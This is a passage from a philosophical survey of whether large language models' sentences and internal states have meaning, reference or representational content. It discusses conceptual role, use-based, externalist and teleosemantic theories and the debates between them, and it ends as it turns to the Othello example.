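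Floridi and colleagues accept that models have systematic relations among their states, but reply that people's conceptual roles rest on their senses and social practices, and that models merely inherit the resulting structure. They add that "inheritance is not possession", although inheriting something normally means coming to possess it. Their more serious point is that a person's concept of a cup is related to seeing and holding cups as well as to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill agree that a text-trained model lacks this part of the role. They compare the model's concepts to the concept of water before anyone knew about H2O, which was incomplete but not meaningless. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether part of a conceptual role is enough for meaning.

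Bender and Koller also hold that meaning requires communicative intentions. Piantadosi and Hill answer that a model has intentions in a thin sense, because its words arise from structured internal states, and that it probably does some implicit planning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, deny that models can have the right kind of intentions. They also reject the attempt to define meaning by conceptual roles instead of intentions.

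### Prediction as compression

Sobieszek and Price give a different reason to think that a model trained to predict text would pick up more than grammar. Their argument has five steps:

1. To predict text well, a model needs probabilities for far more sequences than it can store. With GPT-3's vocabulary, there are more possible sequences of 18 tokens than atoms in the universe.
2. So the model must compress this information.
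3. Compression requires finding regularities.
4. Some regularities in text concern its content as well as its grammar.
5. So a model that predicts text well enough has picked up regularities of content.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so training GPT-3 to make the actual next token more probable is the same as training it to encode text in fewer bits. In the earlier example of "Paris is the capital of", "France" had a probability of 0.70, so storing it takes about 0.51 bits. "Fashion" and "romance" are just as grammatical, so a model that had learned only grammar would have no basis for favoring any of the three. At one-third each, "France" would take 1.58 bits. To do better, the model has to learn something about how people write about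 Paris.

Compression also explains why models can handle new cases. A rule for addition takes up much less space than a list of sums, so limited space favors learning the rule, or at least part of it. GPT-3's ability to translate is a better example of step 4. GPT-3 probably learned to translate from texts that appear in several languages, but pairing "piccolo" with "small" requires a regularity that connects words with the same meaning, and grammar doesn't provide one.

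The argument shows that "statistical" doesn't mean "grammatical only", contrary to what Floridi and Chiriatti's phrase "syntactic (statistical)" suggests, but it doesn't show that the model's states have meaning. File-compression software also exploits regularities in text, and nobody thinks this gives its states meaning. Sobieszek and Price don't hold that a word's meaning is just which words it appears with. To conclude from their argument that the model's states have meaning, one needs a theory such as conceptual role semantics, on which meaning consists of the right regularities among the right states.

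Sobieszek and Price also describe limits that would hold even for a perfectly trained text predictor. Under the regularity limit, it can give the right answer only if right answers show up as regularities in language. Under the priming limit, the user must also be able to pick out the relevant regularity through the prompt, without gestures, tone of voice or shared surroundings. "When was Bernoulli born?" could be about several mathematicians, but a longer prompt solves the problem. No prompt could get a model trained in 2020 to report what happened at the 2022 Winter Olympics.

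Later systems have loosened both limits. A model that searches the web can find the Olympic results, and a user can now show a model a photograph instead of describing it. The limits therefore came from predicting text from a fixed body of text, which is how Sobieszek and Price defined them. A model's failure to get past them is little evidence of whether its words have meaning, since a person who had been asleep since 2020 wouldn't know the Olympic results either, and that person's words would still have meaning.

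### Syntax and semantics

Sobieszek and Price follow the philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin, who argued in 2021 that the contrast between syntax and semantics no longer helps in debates about AI. Peregrin thinks the two terms are so unclear in this context that they provide only "an illusion of explanation". He distinguishes a narrow sense of syntax, the rules for forming sentences, from a broad sense that also includes the rules for inferring one sentence from another.

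This is a problem for the claim that GPT-3 has only syntax. If "syntax" means the rules for forming sentences, the claim is false, because those rules give no reason to choose "France" over "fashion". In the broad sense, syntax includes the inference from "A is north of B" to "B is south of A", which a conceptual role theorist would count as part of what "north" means. "Semantics" is also unclear. If it requires consciousness, then saying that GPT-3 has no semantics just means that it isn't conscious.

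Even without the terms "syntactic" and "semantic", one can still ask Searle's question of what connects a model's word "north" to the direction north. Floridi and Chiriatti can't answer that question just by calling the model "syntactic".

### Meaning as use

The second family of theories starts from what people do with words. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the right piece. He called such activities language games. "Slab" has a meaning in this game because there are right and wrong things to bring, and both players can check whether the assistant brought the right one. Wittgenstein also held that nobody can list strict rules for using ordinary words. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that AI researchers unintentionally illustrated this point when they gave up on handwritten rules and turned to statistics.

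In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) uses this tradition to argue that the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. Gubelmann thinks words get their meaning from norms of use, not from corresponding to things, which would make the problem seem pressing. "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" doesn't because English speakers have norms for using only the first. People who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can infer the norms from the patterns.

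Floridi and colleagues attribute to Gubelmann the claim that models take part in norm-governed practices through fine-tuning on human feedback. But Gubelmann's 2024 paper relies on patterns in training text, and *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes it that way too. Gubelmann's version covers GPT-3 as a base model, while the fine-tuning version covers only later assistants. The fine-tuning version has the advantage of being closer to how the builder's assistant learns, because people correct the model's own use of words when they rate its answers.

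Gubelmann also adds two more islanders to the octopus story, who have become experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them long enough, it could give good advice about the bear without any contact with bears or sticks. The example won't persuade Harnad or Floridi, who both expect ungrounded systems to give good answers.

Harnad responds in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a published exchange with chatbots. He repeats that understanding words requires being able to interact with the things they refer to. He also thinks sentience is necessary, but says he can't explain why.

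A use theorist can also make Harnad's first point. The norms for using "dog" include applying it to dogs, which a model trained only on text never gets to do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point, that even a theory based on inference needs statements such as "this is a cat" to link language with perception. In *Introduction*, a survey of essays on language models, Durt and Krämer describe Durt's related distinction between "co-text", the numerical relations between pieces of text, and the wider context in which people use text. Durt thinks models transform co-text but lack that context. On this view, GPT-3 had access to only part of the use of "dog". A model that can name the animal in a photograph, and accept correction when the animal is really a wolf, has access to more.

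Gubelmann's case also has an internal problem. He argues that model states don't need grounding because there is no reason to treat them as symbols, and part of his evidence is that language models were bad at systematic reasoning, such as drawing valid deductions. But he also adopts the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, on which the meaning of a claim is its place in a network of inferences, so a system that is bad at inference would also be bad at meaning. Models have since written proofs that pass a computer check, which helps his claim that they can learn norms of inference but weakens his evidence that they don't work with anything like symbols. He wrote that new evidence of such symbols would mean reconsidering the argument.

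### Taking part in the practice

In Brandom's account, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. If you say "This ball is red", others can also hold you to "This ball is not white all over". They couldn't if you had only said "This ball is old", and that is a difference in meaning between "red" and "old". Others can also ask for your reasons, and if you have none, you lose your entitlement to the claim. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

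Floridi and colleagues use this account against Gubelmann. They argue that models are used within a practice of giving reasons but don't take part in it. A model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend. A reward signal changes its parameters, but the model doesn't decide whether to accept the signal as a reason. If the claim is wrong, the people who built, deployed or used the model are responsible. They conclude that models can hallucinate but can't really lie.

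Part of Brandom's account is easy to test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes measuring whether a model sticks to what its claims commit it to. For example, anyone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is in France. A model that did well would behave as if it had commitments. Gubelmann notes, however, that following a norm requires being able to decide not to follow it, while merely acting in accordance with it does not. Consistent answers can't show whether a model is following a norm or only acting in accordance with it.

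Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this is true in principle. He describes conversation with a model as a new kind of language game in which only people decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences. The output has no standing until someone takes it up. He argues that having commitments is a position in a practice, like holding an office, rather than an ability, so nothing a model does, however capable it becomes, could give it commitments. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

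*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) draws a more generous conclusion about a different kind of system. Its agents start without language and develop signals because they are rewarded for succeeding at shared tasks. According to the paper, these signals meet the criteria for a language game, since the agents use them regularly, in coordinated activity, and with public standards of correctness. Fenoglio would disagree, because he thinks conventions among machines become norms only when people take them up. The agents' behavior still suggests that a signal can be right or wrong for a system that nobody holds responsible. It doesn't show that GPT-3 takes part in language games, since GPT-3 learned from a record of people playing them.

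### Accountability and meaning

Brandom's theory makes accountability necessary for meaning, but it doesn't require every sentence to have an accountable author. "Refund" means what it does because English speakers hold one another to claims about refunds. Once that practice exists, a sentence containing the word can have meaning even if whatever produced it has no commitments. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The chatbot had made no commitment, but its sentence had enough meaning for the tribunal to work out what the passenger had been told.

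Some recent work drawing on Brandom also fits this division. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) is about models that state claims more strongly than the evidence allows, leaving readers to reason from them while nobody is accountable for the error. Such claims must already mean something to mislead readers. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau argues that models may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, and he uses commitment and accountability to explain what is missing.

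Floridi and colleagues could reply that all this concerns what the sentence means to readers, and that the model still means nothing by it. They have a good case if meaning something requires asserting it, since asserting does seem to involve being accountable for what one says. But accountability seems less essential to having concepts. A three-year-old who says that the dog is outside can mean it, although nobody would hold her responsible for much if she were wrong.

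Fenoglio's open question about institutions suggests the same conclusion. Suppose a legislature made an artificial system responsible for its claims, with its own funds to pay damages. The system might write the same sentence about Paris the day before the law took effect and the day after. The law could make it responsible for the sentence overnight, but it would be strange if the system also began to mean something by the sentence only then.

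## Do the sentences a model writes refer to anything?

The tribunal in the Air Canada case took the chatbot's sentence to be about Air Canada and its refunds, and readers do much the same with almost anything a model writes. If GPT-3 writes "Peano was Italian," they take the sentence to be about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and call it true because he was Italian. Some philosophers think the sentence is about nobody, while others think these readers are right. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that anything inside the model represents Peano, since a rubber stamp could print the same sentence with nothing inside it that represents him.

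### How an ignorant speaker can refer

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. To refer to Peano, a model would then have to know which facts about him belong to the description. But Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that the view is wrong even for human speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a Kripke-style example, adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first sees Peano's name on an unreliable website that credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her math teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false. She has said something false about Peano, but if the name referred to whoever fits her description, she would have said something true about Gödel.

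In Kripke's alternative picture, someone attaches a name to a person, either in that person's presence, as parents do with a baby, or by a description. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, forming a chain of communication. A man who heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace may not remember who mentioned him, and may be unable to tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to Feynman. Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

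Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words in the 1970s. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other people in his community who could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labor. Kripke's and Putnam's theories are both forms of externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its history and surroundings.

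### Does a model join the chain or copy its products?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) applied externalism to language models. They reject the octopus argument's assumption that a model's training data is mere form, because the data consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use." If Lucy can refer to Peano without meeting him or knowing anything true about him, a model's ignorance shouldn't prevent it from doing so either. On their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano. They accept that Kripke's condition may require some intention, but think it must be very slight, such as a general intention to be part of the community. They know of no clear argument either way on whether models can have such an intention.

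Other philosophers dispute the starting point. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally ground what it refers to, so we can't easily infer the reference of a model's words from the history of its training data. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who locate meaning in the speaker's mind.

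Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to complete the externalist argument while assuming that models have no intentions. He is concerned with what words refer to, not with what a speaker has in mind. People usually say names without forming a new intention each time, so he thinks the intention matters only when someone first picks up a name. After that, the name keeps its reference unless the speaker decides to use it differently. The initial intention keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, and Koch argues that a model's design can do the same. Developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts, and a model without intentions can't decide to name an aardvark Napoleon. He extends the argument from names to many general words.

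The disputed step is the claim that design can replace intention. Koch had said that models use words "in just the same way" as people. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that they don't, because models learn from statistics about where words occur and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that he was describing what developers built models to do, not how the models do it. A speaker also doesn't need to be able to recognize Peano to refer to him.

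Green proposes an easier route to reference, based on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act: uttering words as words of a language. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with its grammar in mind but without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Dust that settled into the same shapes would contain no words. Green thinks models are like the speaker, not the dust, because they are sensitive to grammar. Koch replies that even a phatic act requires an intention to produce words of the language. A competent speaker whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". But the cough is an accident, unlike a model's grammatical sentences, so the example doesn't show that an intention is required. Koch himself argues that design can replace intention for names, and Green could say the same about phatic acts.

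Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, raises a more serious objection. He argues that a model processes its training texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences. Similarly, someone could count how often "and" occurs in Wheeler's philosophy books, and the count wouldn't depend on what the books were about. Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's description of its own training. That is poor evidence, since its output also stated that the model was repeating public documentation, but the comparison with counting doesn't depend on it.

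Unlike a word count, though, a model puts the words back into use. It writes "Peano" in answers to questions about Peano, usually along with facts about him, because people wrote about him that way. A tape recorder would also meet Koch's condition, since it can't rename an aardvark either, but that needn't mean the condition is too easy to meet. A recording of someone saying "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" is about Napoleon, and nobody thinks the recorder needed an intention. The harder problem is that a model puts together new sentences, whereas a recorder plays back whole sentences that people have said.

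### Are intentions needed to fix a meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models Are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Pronouns and words such as "tall" raise the same issue. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing Malik,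 who is five, with other boys his age, and false if the speaker is comparing him with everyone.

We can test the premise with the word "bank." Suppose a model writes the following two sentences:

- Asked for the first line of a story, it writes "They met at the bank at noon."
- Asked where to cash a check, it writes "Try the bank on Main Street."

A human novelist who wrote the first sentence might already have been picturing a river. The model might continue it with a line of customers in one run and with mud and ducks in another, and there may be no fact about which kind of bank the first sentence was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem right about this case, at least if nothing in the model had already settled the matter. But the sentence isn't meaningless. Unlike a random string of letters, it implies on either reading that at least two people met at noon.

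In the second sentence, the question leaves only one sensible reading of "bank", but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that the word means a financial institution here. They say the same about "bat" when a model is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can. Sita's case doesn't support this, because it shows only that a speaker's intention can override the context when the two conflict. Context might still settle what a word means when there is no intention.

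So ambiguity alone supports only the weaker conclusion that some of a model's sentences have no single definite meaning. To show that a model's sentences have no meaning at all, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, and that a speaker's intention settles which language's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. But other things can also settle this. A stamp prints English because someone had it made to do so. Similarly, developers train a model on English text and its users write to it in English, so it would be strange if nothing made its reply English.

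### Could a model have the right intentions?

The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind are implicit. They consist of connections between a speaker's internal representations and what the speaker says, so the speaker doesn't have to think about conventions. If Sita's belief about the animal leads her to say "bat," that is enough for her to mean the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack the intentions needed to refer to things. One reason they give is that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. But the training objective doesn't fully describe what a model learns to do. GPT-3, for example, can translate. They also argue that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. This is true of the vector the network looks up at the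 start, but attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

Their point about sampling is more interesting. Someone giving directions to New York University can word them in many ways, but the directions stay the same. A model choosing the next token may be choosing between different claims. In the earlier example, it could have written that Paris is the capital of France or of fashion. This suggests that the model had no definite message before it started writing. But an operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and it would be odd if changing this setting gave the model's words a meaning.

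They define implicit intentions as connections between representations and behavior, so their second premise depends partly on what researchers find inside models. An internal state that represented river banks and led the model to write "bank" would seem to meet this definition.

### Replies to externalists and conceptual role theorists

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are externalists, but they deny that externalism removes the need for intentions. Kripke's own account includes an intention. In their view, Lucy defers to the website because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading it, and this concept explains her later use of the name. If she then named an aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept. They think a model has no such concepts, so it can't defer to anyone.

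The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name used by a system could refer to the dominant causal source of the information associated with that name in training, even if the system has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one starting vector for "Muhammad," although millions of people have that name. On this proposal, if the main source was a famous boxer, a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

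This is a good objection to a theory that considers only training data, but the model presumably gets the customer's name from the conversation or the lender's records. Koch allows that a model can pick up a name from a chat message and use it with the same reference for the rest of the chat. Wheeler gives a similar example from ordinary software. He and his son are both called Samuel, share an e-mail account and receive automated messages from Bank of America. Each message refers to only one of them, because the name came from that man's customer form, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

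Conceptual role theorists would say that a model can mean something by "and" if it follows the right rules, such as inferring A from "A and B." Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND gate, an electrical circuit, has the same structure. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the ones could stand for high voltages or bright lights. The structure amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B are already claims that can be true or false. Like the compass example, this shows that structure leaves several interpretations open. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye take for granted that a model's sentences don't express claims, so their reply can't establish that those sentences lack meaning.

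### Why the outputs seem meaningful

If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window," it hasn't said anything. Someone who reads the trail as a sentence has to decide whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning," a meaning that readers assign by pretending that a competent speaker produced the marks. They think readers do the same with a model's output. When a chatbot writes that a bat can fly, readers take it to mean the animal, because that reading answers their question and is more likely to teach them something. Readers can gain knowledge this way even though the model hasn't told them anything.

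But a model's output about mammals is worth interpreting because it depends on what people wrote about them, while the ant's trail has no such connection to anything people wrote. Calling both kinds of meaning "ersatz" hides this difference. It also makes errors awkward to describe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define a hallucination as a sentence that is false "on its most natural interpretation," because on their view the sentence itself is not false.

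### Libraries and photocopiers

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how a model could produce meaningful sentences without beliefs, desires or intentions. They build on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because its words trace back to an author's, even if the page blew into the copier. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

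To explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, they start with simpler programs. A program that draws single words at random from a collection of texts copies each word, so its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564," the sentence as a whole would be a fluke, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of writing. A second program replaces the name in an existing sentence with another name at random. Its output "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

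A language model preserves more than grammar, since grammatical sentences can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it also preserves intelligibility, so that someone could understand its sentences by the conventions of English. A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. The words get their meanings from the training texts, and the model's sensitivity to intelligibility lets it combine them into sentences.

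Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but not that models preserve it. They imagine a language with English's grammar and word statistics but wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would write the same sentences, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copy whatever the words meant, and Lucy would fail a similar test. If the website had contained the same words but "Peano" had been someone else's name, she would have said the same words to her teacher, and they would have been about that other person. Externalists expect this, because they hold that history can change what words refer to without changing the words a speaker uses.

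### Names that a model invents

Copying can't explain a name nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight," who was critical to the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction that ended it. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, although no text in the training data uses it for him. They also describe a case in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes them. This case is harder because the parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

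If the model has no intentions, perhaps some person's intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- People who rate outputs during fine-tuning might supply the intentions. But a base model could probably perform the same task, and its invented names would have an equally good claim to refer.
- The model's creators might have intended its words to refer. A thermometer can similarly display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But one team might build a model to measure the probability of sentences while another builds an identical model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
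- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the name would seem to refer even if a program had generated the prompt at random.
- Readers might give the name its reference by interpreting it, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising option. But if a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

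Wheeler defends a version of the second option. He denies that ChatGPT joins chains of communication, but thinks its sentences can be true because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. In his example, a thermostat displays a true statement about the temperature without intending anything. On his view, an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that came into existence by accident would produce no true statements, because it would have no designers and no training on human writing. His account fits assistants better than it fits GPT-3 as a base model, which OpenAI trained to continue text, whether true or false. Koch's argument applies to both, since continuing text is enough to carry on people's use of a name.

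Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the problem disappears if models have intentions after all. According to interpretationism, a view they take from Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well enough. We can predict a good deal about a friend by saying that she wants coffee, but almost nothing about an apple by saying that it wants to fall. If a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history and then writes that Lu teaches students and reads French, the easiest way to predict this is to say that the model believes what it read. On this view, a model can intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre without being conscious or having any particular internal state.

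This argument is only as convincing as the judgment that the new names refer, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying that they do. There is also a simpler explanation of how they could refer. Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do the same. The training texts contain many examples of writers introducing a name and saying whom it stands for. If a model can inherit the meanings of words and the structure of sentences, it might inherit this practice too. The new name would then refer to whoever fits the description, and the familiar words in the description would get their reference from the training texts.

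### Chatbot speech as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless, but gives a fuller account of what readers do with them. He thinks readers play a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop. In a game where the floor is lava, the real carpet determines where the players must imagine lava. Similarly, the text on the screen determines what readers must imagine a fictional speaker has said.

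Mallory's main example is ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she was more likely engaging with a character, like someone who cries at a play, and didn't want a colleague watching.

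Make-believe can also convey facts. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we learn from Siri in much the same way when it gives Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso. How much we should trust the answer depends on how the system works, which is why Siri is a better source than a Ouija board.

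Mallory's account fits ELIZA and companion chatbots, but it is less convincing for ordinary questions. He applies it even to pocket calculators, yet few people who read "12" on a calculator seem to imagine that someone has told them the answer. They only need to know what the numeral stands for and that the device is reliable. Someone who asks a model for the capital of Burkina Faso may likewise only need to know what the words in the answer mean and that the model is reliable.

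### One familiar name and one new one

The positions differ most clearly over sentences like "Peano was Italian" and "Marion Starlight died in 1794." Mandelkern and Linzen, Wheeler and Mallory developed their accounts for existing words, so their entries for the invented name "Marion Starlight" are extrapolations.

| Position | "Peano was Italian" | "Marion Starlight died in 1794" |
| --- | --- | --- |
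| Mandelkern and Linzen | About Peano, because of the name's history | The name has no history to inherit, so it needs another source of reference |
| Koch | About Peano, because the model's design continues people's use of the name | About whoever fits the description, if the model introduced the name that way |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | About nobody, though readers supply Peano | About nobody, though readers may supply Robespierre |
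| Lederman and Mahowald, if models are like libraries | About Peano, by derivative reference | About nobody, unless some person's intentions supply a reference |
| Lederman and Mahowald, if models have intentions | About Peano | About the person the model intended |
| Wheeler | About Peano, because designers built the model to give true answers | About Robespierre, if naming people on request is part of what they built it to do |
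| Mallory | About Peano, but only within the make-believe | About whoever the fictional speaker has named |

The case that the familiar name, "Peano", refers is stronger. Everyone accepts that a photocopied name inherits its reference from the original. The case for "Peano" only needs this inheritance to extend to new sentences, written by a process that reliably keeps "Peano" in sentences about Peano. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best examples, such as the bank in the story, neither the context nor the word's history settles the meaning, but one or the other does for "Peano" in an answer about mathematicians.

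It is much less clear that the invented name refers to Robespierre. The description also fits Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon fairly well, since both were members of the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre in the Thermidorian Reaction. Nobody told GPT-4 whom to choose, and it never wrote down a choice, so the name refers specifically to Robespierre only if something in the model had already singled him out. Researchers could look for evidence of this by stopping the text just after the description and asking the model many times, always from that point, who Marion Starlight is. If the answers were divided between Robespierre and Saint-Just, it would be hard to argue that the model had chosen either. If the answer was nearly always Robespierre, the model might have chosen him earlier, or it might just be guessing the most famous person who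 fits, as a reader would.

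## Do a model's internal states represent the world?

Whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre may depend on whether anything inside GPT-4 had singled him out before it wrote the name. A model's words may inherit their reference from the people who used them before, whether or not the network contains anything about Paris or Peano. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2023 preprint published in a journal in 2026, that some of a language model's internal states are about things in the world even if the model trained only on text. They don't claim that such a model understands anything. Representing something doesn't require understanding it, as with the cells in the visual cortex that represent edges.

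### Five kinds of grounding

The learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary could only go from symbols to more symbols. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and likewise seems to go only from vectors to more vectors. The vector grounding problem is to explain how these vectors could be about anything outside the model without a person to interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the debate has suffered because researchers use "grounding" to mean five different things.

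| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to | Example for "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referential | The thing it is about | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A mental image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words or concepts | "Pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word | Two people working out that they mean the same thing by "dog" |
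| Epistemic | A store of information | A database of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. An image of a dog is another representation, so connecting the word "dog" to it doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. The same is true of a definition or a database entry. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them. They also use the argument about images against Harnad's 1990 proposal. This is a little unfair, because Harnad's images come from light that real objects reflect, so they already have a causal connection to those objects.

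### Information and selection

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke in an empty forest doesn't represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of what else is needed from teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers developed mainly for animal minds. An internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through a causal chain that may be long and indirect.
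2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information, which the system uses.

The second condition gives the state a function, so the state can be wrong. A heart both thumps and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals alive. Similarly, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, these cells respond to an edge that isn't there. Under the theory, this is an error because the cells' function is to detect edges.

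Language models meet the first condition fairly easily, since what people write depends on what the world is like. The second is harder to meet because training rewards a base model only for predicting tokens, so its states might have the function of tracking the word "Paris" rather than the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that predicting tokens can be a means to something else. They offer one argument about fine-tuning and a more tentative one about text prediction alone.

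### Training for accuracy

Suppose raters compare two answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" and prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true. The training algorithm then makes "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less so. After many such comparisons, the internal states that remain are the ones that helped the model give true answers. "Canberra" is the right answer because of a fact about Australia, not because of which words usually follow the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking facts about the world. A model can still hallucinate, because a state can fail to perform its function.

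The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure, and that since base models are already impressive, it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate, since many simple animals have states with content. But their reply raises the question, posed in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, of whether models could do just as well without referential grounding.

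Coelho Mollo and Millière have a theory on which a model's internal states could represent the world. They imagine an untrained network that, by chance, starts out with the same parameters as a trained model. It would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing because they have no training history. So on this theory, we couldn't determine whether a network's states have content from a complete description of its parameters unless we also knew how it came to have them.

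Cojocariu accepts that an animal's history matters to whether its internal states represent the world, but thinks models have the wrong kind of history. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas a model loses reward for a false answer only if a rater objects. Cojocariu therefore argues that training selects for language that raters find acceptable, and that the raters, rather than the model, are connected to the world.

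In the Australian example, if most raters believed that Sydney was the capital, training would favor "Sydney", and the internal states that remained after training would track what raters believe. When raters are right, the training history doesn't show whether the states track the facts or the raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly what a state represents once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. But the question is also practical, because a model whose states track the facts would give different answers from one whose states track raters' beliefs wherever raters are wrong.

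Cojocariu's objection is weaker where no rater judges the answer. Developers also train models on programming problems by running the code, and a program that crashes earns no reward, however good it looks. This training is closer to the frog's situation, although it selects for states that track what programs do rather than states that track Australia.

### A board game inside a text predictor

The argument from text prediction alone, like Sobieszek and Price's, starts from compression, the idea that keeping track of a situation takes less storage than memorizing all the ways people describe it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives a model's internal states a function only in limited domains, and their main example is the board game Othello.

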